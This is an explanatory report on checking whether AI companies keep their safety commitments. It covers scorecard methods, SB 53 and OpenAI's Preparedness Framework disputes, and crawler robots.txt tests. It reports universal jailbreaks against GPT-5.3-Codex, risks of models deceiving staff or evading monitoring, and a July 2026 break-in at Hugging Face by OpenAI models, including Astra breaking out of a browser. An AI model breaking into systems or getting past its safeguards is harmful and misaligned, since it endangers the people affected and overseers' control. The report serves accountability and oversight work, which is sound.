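| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
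| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting makes up 23% of the total and model-weight security only 10%. If each commitment counted equally instead, the overall average would fall from 52% to 48%, and Microsoft would overtake Google.

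The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done under each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. They counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1.

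Companies got no credit for stated plans or vague evidence. Meta said it planned to set up a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak its models, but scored zero because it gave no evidence of having done so. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the commitment required.

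### One indicator, two companies

One of the three indicators for weight security is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it for their jobs. The researchers' written test requires controls on the weights themselves, so limits on access to data or code don't count.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it limits access to its "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools" to authorised employees who need it for their role. The researchers gave this zero, reasoning that protecting cloud infrastructure is not the same as protecting model weights.

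The researchers gave Google the point on the grounds that it uses access controls to limit access to personnel who need it for business purposes. They didn't mention weights here either, and the source they listed appears to be Google's general description of how it protects its production services. On a neighbouring indicator, they gave Google zero because they had found no information about the security of its Gemini models' weights.

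It is hard to see why Google earned a point for weight security and Cohere did not. Without that point, Google would drop from 23 points to 22, level with Microsoft, and the number of companies with no points for weight security would rise from 11 to 12. The overall results would barely change, but the current scores would mislead a reader comparing Google and Cohere on security.

Scorers can catch inconsistencies in their marking by scoring one indicator for every company in a single sitting, with the quoted passages side by side. If they finish one company before starting the next, they will find it harder to remember how strict they were.

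### The results, and which average to quote

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%.

The average is less certain, because it differs between versions of the paper.

| Version | Average in the abstract | Average in the results | Weight security in the abstract | Weight security in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
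| Full-length paper | 52% | 52.3% | 17% | 16.7% |
| Conference paper | 54% | 53.3% | 17% | 22.9% |
| Conference web page | 52% | (none) | 17% | (none) |

The scores in the full-length paper add up to 251 of 480 points, or 52.3%. The results in the conference version imply 256 points, or 53.3%. Three of the five extra points come from weight security and two from information sharing. Neither total gives 54%. The conference web page still has the older figure of 52%. "Just over half" is accurate for all of these figures, and anyone quoting a decimal place should say which version it comes from.

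The gap in weight security matters more, because it comes from a decision about one company. The appendix to the full-length paper gives Palantir all three points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, but the grid in the same document gives it none. The average score is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks and 16.7% if it gets zero. The conference paper uses the higher average but still reports that 11 companies scored zero and that none got full marks, which can't be right if Palantir got all three points. Without Palantir, to which the commitment doesn't apply, the other 15 companies scored 8 points out of 45, or 18%, and ten of them scored zero.

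Default points also inflate other totals. IBM received four for marking audio and images, which its flagship models don't produce. Excluding those points from both its score and the maximum would give it 12 out of 26, or 46% instead of 53%.

### When a zero means silence

Because a zero in this research can mean silence as well as failure, most of the zeros for weight security amount to "not shown".

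Anthropic's scores illustrate the problem. It was the only company to earn the point for an insider-threat programme, but it got zero for limiting access to model weights. A company that watches its own staff for signs of theft very probably also restricts who can access the weights, so it is more likely that Anthropic hadn't published a statement that met the test.

Some zeros may also mean that the commitment didn't apply to the model being scored. The White House commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but anyone could download the weights of several of the flagship models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4. Meta still had to protect weights it hadn't released, but searching for security measures around Llama 3.3 was a poor way to check whether it did.

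A more informative scorecard would replace the 17% with counts. Of the 48 marks for weight security, companies earned eight with evidence, three didn't apply because they were Palantir's, and 37 were "not shown". None of the marks was a finding that a company had failed to protect its weights. The headline "Companies score 17% on security" would therefore be wrong, although a reader of the abstract would naturally write it.

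Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish something, so publishing nothing does count against them there. On the seven indicators for this commitment, Anthropic scored 100%, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia each scored 86%. OpenAI, which came first overall, scored 71%, as did Cohere, Meta and Microsoft.

Even this ranking depends on how strictly the scorers read each document. Companies could earn a point for reporting their models' limitations. OpenAI didn't get it because its o1 report didn't describe them comprehensively, but Google got it for a short section at the end of its Gemini report, and Cohere got it for listing the languages its model supports.

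### Which companies gain

Scoring by disclosure favours companies that write a lot about themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A follows 27 of the 30 practices and publishes evidence for 40% of those 27, while company B follows 18 and publishes evidence for 80% of those 18. A would score about 11 points and B about 14, so B would rank higher despite following fewer practices.

This may partly explain the clearest pattern in the results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The researchers suggest that early signatories, who also scored higher, had business practices that fitted the commitments better. But the Forum's members are large companies under heavy public scrutiny, with staff to write policies and reports, so they could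 have scored higher even with the same practices as the other companies.

Membership itself also earned points. All six members got two points for information sharing, and the reason given for one of those points is that the Forum "shares information as desired". This shows that a channel exists, but not that Google or Meta used it. The two points account for at most 7 of the 33 percentage points in the gap, so most of the gap has some other cause.

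The evidence rules create a second bias because a company's own statements can raise its score, but outside evidence can't lower it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming on the scorecard, based largely on its own report on a later model, o1. Both accounts may be true, but the scoring rules excluded the Post's.

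The researchers and Transformer disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The researchers gave OpenAI a point for extending the scheme to problems with its models, but Transformer reported that it excluded such problems. The researchers cite OpenAI's original announcement from 2023, so a later change to the scheme wouldn't explain why they gave the point. A checker should read the scheme's rules as they stood at the end of 2024 before repeating either claim.

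Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the same article, thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. The promise on bug bounties, for example, was so vague that a scheme excluding many model problems would arguably still satisfy it. A yes-or-no indicator gives that scheme and a much better one the same score.

### Publishing more without doing more

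A company can raise its score by describing things it already does. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2023 the index team gathered public information itself, and the average score was 37 out of 100. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise. Some of this information only clarified existing practice, as when several companies stated for the first time that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

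That rise is a real improvement in a transparency index, which is meant to measure disclosure. But a scorecard about keeping promises could make companies look safer for the same rise when they had only disclosed more.

The White House researchers argue that it is reasonable to judge the companies by what they make public, because the commitments were prominent public promises and the companies say they support transparency. They also consider the method fair because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". At least one company met every indicator for weight security, which they say suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

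The third argument is the strongest. A company can state that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it. But this only shows that silent companies could have published something. It doesn't make their silence evidence of bad security or help a reader learn whose weights are safest. The second argument supports the objection, since a company that controls its score by publishing can improve it without changing anything else.

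Rewarding disclosure still has a practical benefit, because once a company has publicly described a security measure, an auditor can look for it, an employee can contradict the description, and a regulator can ask for records. The researchers recommend that future commitments require each company to report, perhaps six months after signing, what it did about every promise and whether it would have done so anyway. They praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, but note that the page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

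### Two other indexes

The White House scorecard was a one-time exercise, but two regular indexes cover some of the same companies: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *AI Safety Index* grades how responsibly companies manage risks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

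| | White House scorecard | Transparency index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Indicators | 30, with equal weight | 100 | 37, with weights left to each grader |
| Who supplies the information | The researchers, from company publications | Seven companies in their own reports; the index team for the other six | The institute, from public sources including news, plus a survey that five companies answered |
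| Who grades | The researchers | The index team | Seven outside experts |

The safety index's panel can consider evidence that the White House researchers excluded, such as news reports and lawsuits, so a company's conduct can lower its grade. For example, the panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", although Anthropic still came first. However, outsiders can't retrace the grading as easily. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how closely the seven experts agreed.

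Some of its indicators also measure things other than safety practice, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company could run excellent tests and still lose credit on both.

In both indexes, companies that cooperated did better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the institute's survey and took the top five places. In the transparency index, the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all wrote their own reports, while the index team gathered the information for the bottom three, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. Cooperation may raise a score by filling gaps in the evidence, or companies with better practices may be more willing to cooperate. These results can't separate the two explanations.

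The rankings agree only in part.

| Company | White House scorecard | Transparency index | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 out of 100 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Middle group | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | Bottom group | F |
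| xAI | Not scored | 14 out of 100 | F |

The White House scorecard and the safety index ranked the same four companies in nearly the same order, with only OpenAI and Anthropic changing places. Mistral and xAI did badly in both indexes that covered them.

Six companies appear in both the White House scorecard and the transparency index, and IBM's results differ most between the two. It scored lowest of the six on the commitments but had the highest transparency score in the index's history, 95. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects, so different judges are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The projects asked different questions, and IBM wrote its own report for the transparency index. A buyer would learn more about training data from IBM's transparency score and more about red-teaming from the White House scorecard, where IBM got no points for it.

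DeepSeek's results show why openness should not be treated as safety. It was in the same transparency group as Anthropic, but the safety panel gave it a failing grade, partly because it had published no safety framework.

### How quickly the scores go out of date

The White House scores concern models that companies have long since replaced, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't measure how the company behaves in late 2026.

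Scores fell in later editions of the other indexes. The average transparency score dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The team had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by two.

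In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The retreat shows that a company's high score for keeping one set of promises is a poor guide to whether it will keep another. It doesn't show that the earlier scores were wrong, because they covered the eight White House commitments, which didn't include these pledges.

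Small changes in a grade deserve less attention. OpenAI fell from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C in the next edition, but its underlying score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the grade boundary at 2.3. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could easily account for a change that small. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to dismiss.

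Apple, which ranked last on the White House commitments, isn't in either of the later indexes. It would take a new search to find out whether Apple has since done more to keep its promises or only published more about them.

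## Comparing a company's conduct with its own safety framework

To find out whether a company follows its safety framework, a checker has to compare individual rules in the framework with what the company did when it released a particular model. A scorecard can give a company credit for publishing a framework without showing whether the company follows it. Companies usually publish both the rules and a report on each major release. In California, a mismatch between the two can be illegal.

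### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

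SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. The law lets the company decide where to set the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses them. An outsider therefore can't use SB 53 to argue that a threshold is too high, only that the company didn't act on it.

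By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to fulfil its framework. It can include this summary in a system card published with the model. If the company redacts anything, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

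The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore be liable for breaking it, even if it was not liable for saying it had complied.

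The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A watchdog group that finds a breach can publish or report it, but can't sue the company under this law.

### Matching the rules to a release

1. **Save the version of the framework that was in force on the release date.** A later version may contain different rules.
2. **Write out each rule as "if this capability, then this safeguard".** Keep qualifying phrases such as "before external deployment", and read any definitions and appendices that the rule depends on.
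3. **Find the company's own classification of the model.** If the company has already said that the model reached a threshold, the checker doesn't have to prove it.
4. **Look for each safeguard in the release report.** Record what the company did, not just whether it mentioned the subject.

Services that track changes to web pages can help with the first step, but they make mistakes. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdrew a change it had recorded in an OpenAI framework in July 2026. The two saved copies contained the same text, and ConductAtlas' software had produced the difference. A checker should compare both versions before accusing a company of rewriting its rules.

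When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the latest published version of its *Preparedness Framework* was version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, was the first in which the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out and said it was activating the associated safeguards. This completes the third step, and the table covers the fourth.

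| Safeguard for a High model | What OpenAI reported | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls meeting the High standard | Access controls, hardening and monitoring, in general terms; the passage refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a different product | Not shown |
| Safeguards against misuse before external release | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks | In place; whether they were good enough is a separate claim |
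| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that OpenAI considered inadequate for a formal safeguards report | Disputed |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | A free security tool for selected open-source projects, among other things | Met |

The second row shows why the existence of a safeguard and its quality need separate verdicts. Testers working for OpenAI found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past one part of the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its remaining layers of protection made the risk acceptable.

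### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous".

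| Passage | Content | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, risks of a High cyber model | A model that can bypass monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of other risks, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI |
| Framework, safeguards listed beside those risks | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | Critics |
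| Framework, separate entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Critics |
| Framework, arguments a safeguards report can make | One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Critics |
| System card, February 2026 | The intended meaning was that the safeguards apply only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |

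OpenAI's reading fits the rule's apparent purpose. In that part of the table, the only risk that comes from the model itself rather than from a malicious user depends on long-range autonomy. If the safeguards exist to reduce that risk, a model without that autonomy may not need them. The column headings also slightly support OpenAI's reading, because they describe the safeguards as "guidelines" and the misalignment report as a "potential response".

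But the critics' reading fits the wording better. OpenAI attached conditions to other safeguards in the same list, such as "for external deployment", so it could have added one about autonomy. The list of arguments for a safeguards report is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position, because it includes the argument that a model lacks autonomy. This suggests that OpenAI is meant to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report rather than use it as a reason to skip the report.

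OpenAI had already treated several other models as High in biology, so under the literal wording each of them would also have needed a misalignment report. The system card doesn't show whether OpenAI had been ignoring that entry for some time or had always understood it differently.

An interpretation of the framework from before the dispute is useful because nobody was yet defending or attacking a particular release. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that High cyber capabilities "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Like the critics' reading, this includes no condition about autonomy, but the "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

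#### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed good grounds to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't demonstrated it in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up when it failed. But OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

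OpenAI was also much more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy yet. The tests were so weak that OpenAI probably couldn't have ruled out autonomy either. If it had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

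#### A verdict on each claim

A checker could reasonably conclude that the critics read the framework better, but "OpenAI broke its framework" is a larger claim. It also requires evidence about the safeguards and about how OpenAI used the model:

- **OpenAI lacked the safeguards.** This is likely. OpenAI described its monitoring as asynchronous, meaning that it checked what the model had done after the fact and couldn't prevent harm. It also defended itself by arguing that the safeguards weren't required, not that it had them. But monitoring is only one way to satisfy the rule, and the internal records aren't public.
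- **OpenAI deployed the model internally on a large scale.** Not shown. The card confirms that OpenAI used the model internally but doesn't say how widely, and the rule sets no number for "large-scale".
- **OpenAI broke SB 53.** Not shown. This depends on both of the claims above and on whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that OpenAI had to follow under the law at the time.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have followed. The attorney general may still be investigating or may have decided the case wasn't worth pursuing, so the lack of a finding isn't evidence that OpenAI complied.

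### Whether a model had reached "Critical"

A second dispute followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several critics thought the models had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

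A model can meet the Critical definition for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

One incident is poor evidence that a model can attack many systems at every level of severity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading of its wording. But he accepted that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute, because it might require an attack that gives deep control of a computer's operating system.

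The other route to Critical fits the incident better, since one successful attack is enough to show that a model can carry one out. But someone would still have to show that the attack was novel, that the target was well defended and that the models had received only a high-level goal. The threshold doesn't define any of these terms, so people who agree on what happened could still disagree about the classification.

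OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that OpenAI had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High, but didn't mention the unreleased model separately. It also announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had not been involved in the incident.

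On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and called it the first model to receive that designation. This implies that OpenAI had not classified the unreleased July model as Critical, but the company did not explain why, so whether that model met the definition is "not shown".

Outsiders can compare the July model's rating with the Astra decision. In separate tests, Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and gone from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system. If records showed that the July model could do the same, OpenAI would have trouble explaining why it rated that model lower than Astra.

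#### Whether OpenAI halted development

After the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller-scale training continued. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large run intended for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

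This was a substantial slowdown, but not a complete halt. OpenAI could argue that a halt wasn't required, because the rule allows development to continue once the company has specified Critical safeguards. It could also point out that it announced stricter controls for Astra as soon as it suspected that the model was Critical. But version 2 of the framework contains no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising an update. It isn't clear whether a list of controls in a blog post counts as specifying a standard.

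In the best-documented official response in the United States, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its records of the incident (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They suggested that the company may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, but made no finding about its safety framework.

### One company, two frameworks

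In February, Fortune's reporter described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July the reporter described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. This may be because OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its declared framework under SB 53. Its highest cyber tier uses nearly the same definition as Critical, but the framework contains no pledge to halt development and does not require misalignment safeguards for High models. OpenAI instead promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Breaking the halt pledge in July or August therefore would not by itself have violated the framework OpenAI had declared to California.

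It is less certain which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. OpenAI needed a published framework from 1 January, when the law took effect, and the Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate, but the May announcement doesn't show which document had that role earlier.

Before the law took effect, Anthropic similarly said that a new compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

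There is a reasonable case for keeping voluntary commitments separate from enforceable ones, because a company that could be fined for every ambitious promise might stop making them. The drawback is that its most demanding promises may be the ones nobody can enforce. However, SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, regardless of which document a company is describing, so a company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary framework could still be in violation.

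The law also requires less of companies for models they haven't released. The duty to publish a report applies when a developer makes a model available to others, so it did not apply to the unreleased July model. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. The request suggests that OpenAI itself saw a gap in the law's coverage.

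#### Public versions under the EU Code

In Europe, the same OpenAI document serves as the public summary of the fuller safety framework that the Code requires. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's conduct with any rule in the summary. If a rule appears only in the full version, the AI Office can check whether OpenAI follows it, but the public can't. The full European framework may therefore include a pledge to halt even though the summary doesn't.

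Something similar applies to the Code's Model Reports. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards, but these may leave out evidence it gave to the AI Office. It also says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

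System cards can change after release too. The card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) lists dated changes, including a 22 September note that the company had updated some of its alignment tests. A checker should save the release-day version of the card as well as the latest one, because a result that OpenAI added three weeks later doesn't show what the company knew at release.

### When a framework changes

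A company can lawfully weaken its framework and then release a model under the weaker rules. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anyone can then criticise the change and the reasons given for it.

Because companies have 30 days to publish a change, the framework on a company's website may be out of date when a model is released. Suppose a company changes a rule on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. Someone who checked the website on 10 March would compare the model with the old rule. A checker should therefore look again a month after release and ask the company when any new rule took effect. If the change came after the release, the old rule still applies.

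It can also be hard to tell whether a company has changed its framework or clarified it. OpenAI said its note about autonomy in the GPT-5.3-Codex card explained what it had always meant. If the note was instead a material change to the framework under SB 53, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish the modified framework and justify the change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A new version that explicitly mentions autonomy would govern later releases, but it would be weak evidence of what the 2025 wording meant, because OpenAI would have written it after the dispute.

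Some frameworks let a company make exceptions to its commitments without publishing a new version. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. An outsider can check for the public acknowledgement, without which OpenAI couldn't rely on the exception.

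### What makes a framework checkable

California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so the answer will matter beyond California. The two OpenAI disputes suggest that three features would help outsiders most.

Part of OpenAI's Critical definition for AI self-improvement is fairly precise. A model meets it by causing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining this for several months. Outsiders would need internal data to check this, but they would know which data to request. Terms such as "many" critical systems and "novel" strategies are much less precise, which makes it harder to know what evidence to request.

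**Dated versions.** The Preparedness Framework has a version number, a date and a list of changes. The list shows, for example, that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in April 2025, so the lack of a persuasion assessment should not count against a later model. The text of the Frontier Governance Framework has no date or version number, so readers have to get the date from the announcement.

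**Named safeguards.** The Preparedness Framework refers to safeguards "meeting High standard", but the appendix that illustrates them is explicitly not a definitive checklist. OpenAI's August description of its monitoring is more useful because it sets a time limit. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor with access to the alert logs could check whether staff followed this procedure.

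OpenAI could have avoided most of the February dispute with a rule such as "If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity, we will publish a summary of a misalignment report before more than 100 employees use it, whether or not it has long-range autonomy." The figure of 100 is only an example. Outsiders could then have looked for the summary on the day of release, and would have needed OpenAI's records only to check how many employees had used the model before the summary was published.

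## Testing claims on the model and the crawler

Outsiders can watch a company's crawler on their own websites and send prompts to any model it sells, though they can't count the employees who use an unreleased model. These tests give evidence about four claims: that the crawler obeys opt-outs, that the company has described its training data truthfully, that AI-generated output is marked as such, and that published test scores are accurate.

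### Watching a crawler

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes a test that anyone with a web server can copy. The researchers built two simple websites and used robots.txt to bar all crawlers from one and a list of named AI crawlers from the other. They linked to both sites from their own pages so that crawlers would find them, and logged every request for six months, ending in March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the researchers, and seven of them followed robots.txt. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but did not follow it. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without fetching the file.

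The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the closed pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed the file, but only one of 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps inside ChatGPT did. A visit that starts in ChatGPT may therefore come from a crawler that OpenAI doesn't run.

A tester can improve on this design by adding a control:

1. Create pairs of similar pages, link to both from the same places, and close one page in each pair.
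2. Name each crawler in robots.txt instead of relying on a general rule.
3. Ignore the first day after any change to the file. OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust.
4. Log the time, the page, the visitor's IP address and its user agent, the name that a program gives for itself.
5. Count a trial only when the crawler opens the open page, because a crawler that visits neither page hasn't had a real chance to break the rule.

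Anyone can fake a user agent, so the tester also has to confirm that the visitor really was the provider's crawler. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that its crawlers use. According to the trade site PPC Land, the list for GPTBot, which collects training data, had 21 blocks of addresses in August 2026, most of them in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Because anyone can rent a server on Azure, the tester has to check that the visitor's address is on OpenAI's list, not just that it belongs to Microsoft.

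Visitors that don't announce themselves are harder to identify. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six AI browsing agents visit test sites. They could tell the agents from people, and from each other, by details of their network connections, request headers and browsers. This method identifies the software, but not necessarily who is running it.

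#### What a clean log proves

Suppose a crawler has 300 independent chances to open a closed page and takes none of them. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the log at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A crawler that breaks the rule about once in every 100 chances could still produce a clean log. When no violations are observed, the rule of three estimates the highest plausible violation rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. It works well above about 30 trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, applies it to treatments with no observed side effects and also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. For a crawler, the equivalent question is whether the log would reveal a visit the crawler made under another name.

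The trials must also be independent. A crawler may read robots.txt once and then request 30 pages, so all 30 requests depend on that one reading. If 300 requests came from only ten visits, it is safer to count them as ten trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. Spreading the test over many sites and weeks gives a better estimate.

#### What recent tests found

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test. The researchers studied 130 self-identified bots on 36 of their university's websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they also tested four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that complied with the two strictest versions.

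| Crawler | Promised to obey robots.txt? | Only one folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

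The perfect scores are less certain than they look, because Kim and colleagues included crawlers with as few as five requests under each version. Five requests with no violations would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%. GPTBot's two scores are also hard to reconcile. A one-day delay in detecting the new file would explain the 31% only if most of GPTBot's visits came just after the change.

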